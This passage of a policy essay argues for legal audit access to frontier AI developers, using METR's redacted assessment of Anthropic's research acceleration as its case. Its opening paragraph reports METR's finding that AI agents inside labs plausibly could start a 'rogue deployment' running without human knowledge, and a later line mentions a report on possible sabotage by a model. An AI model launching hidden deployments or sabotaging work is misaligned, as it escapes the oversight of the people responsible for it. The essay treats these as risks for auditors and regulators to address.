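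Auditors already have some access of this kind. For the assessment in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Reaching that conclusion required more than published documents, and a single company could not have compared itself with the other three.

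Such access depends mostly on the companies' consent. A White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, but a company can drop an auditor it has hired. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses. METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear, and two months later it criticised the company's argument about automated research. This is some reason to trust METR, but a legal right of access would protect auditors who are less independent.

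### The redacted assessment

METR's latest work at Anthropic shows how much the public can learn through this arrangement. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

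METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

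Readers can still examine part of the case. METR's estimate from Anthropic's index of test scores is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Press coverage left out much of this uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened by claiming that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

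METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Taken literally, this means that if the rate has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate would now be about 1.2 without AI's help. METR gave the direction and rough size of the effect and called its judgment substantially uncertain, but the public cannot see most of the evidence behind that judgment.

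Anthropic's reason for the redactions is better than most claims of trade secrecy. If rapid automation of AI research is dangerous, instructions for achieving it should not be public, especially since rivals would be the most interested in them. However, the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over those rivals, and an outsider cannot tell which motive led to any particular redaction. Cofone and Strandburg argue that decision-makers' claims of this kind should not be taken at face value, and Anthropic itself decided what to remove from an assessment of Anthropic.

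METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This prevents readers from mistaking the public version for the whole case, but they still can't judge whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. That is a real concern because METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it.

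A second auditor with the same access would help more than a longer public version. If two teams read the evidence separately and both arrived at a figure near two, readers would have some reason to trust the estimate without seeing the data. If one team arrived at 1.2 instead, readers would learn how much the estimate depended on judgment. A regulator should also take over decisions about redactions, and could require a reason for each one and a date to reconsider it, since a research method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in a year.

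The regulator would also need the hidden evidence to do its job. The SAFE AI Act would allow the government to hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". An official with only the public version of METR's assessment could not tell whether Anthropic's rate was closer to 1.3 or 3, and so could not enforce a limit of two.
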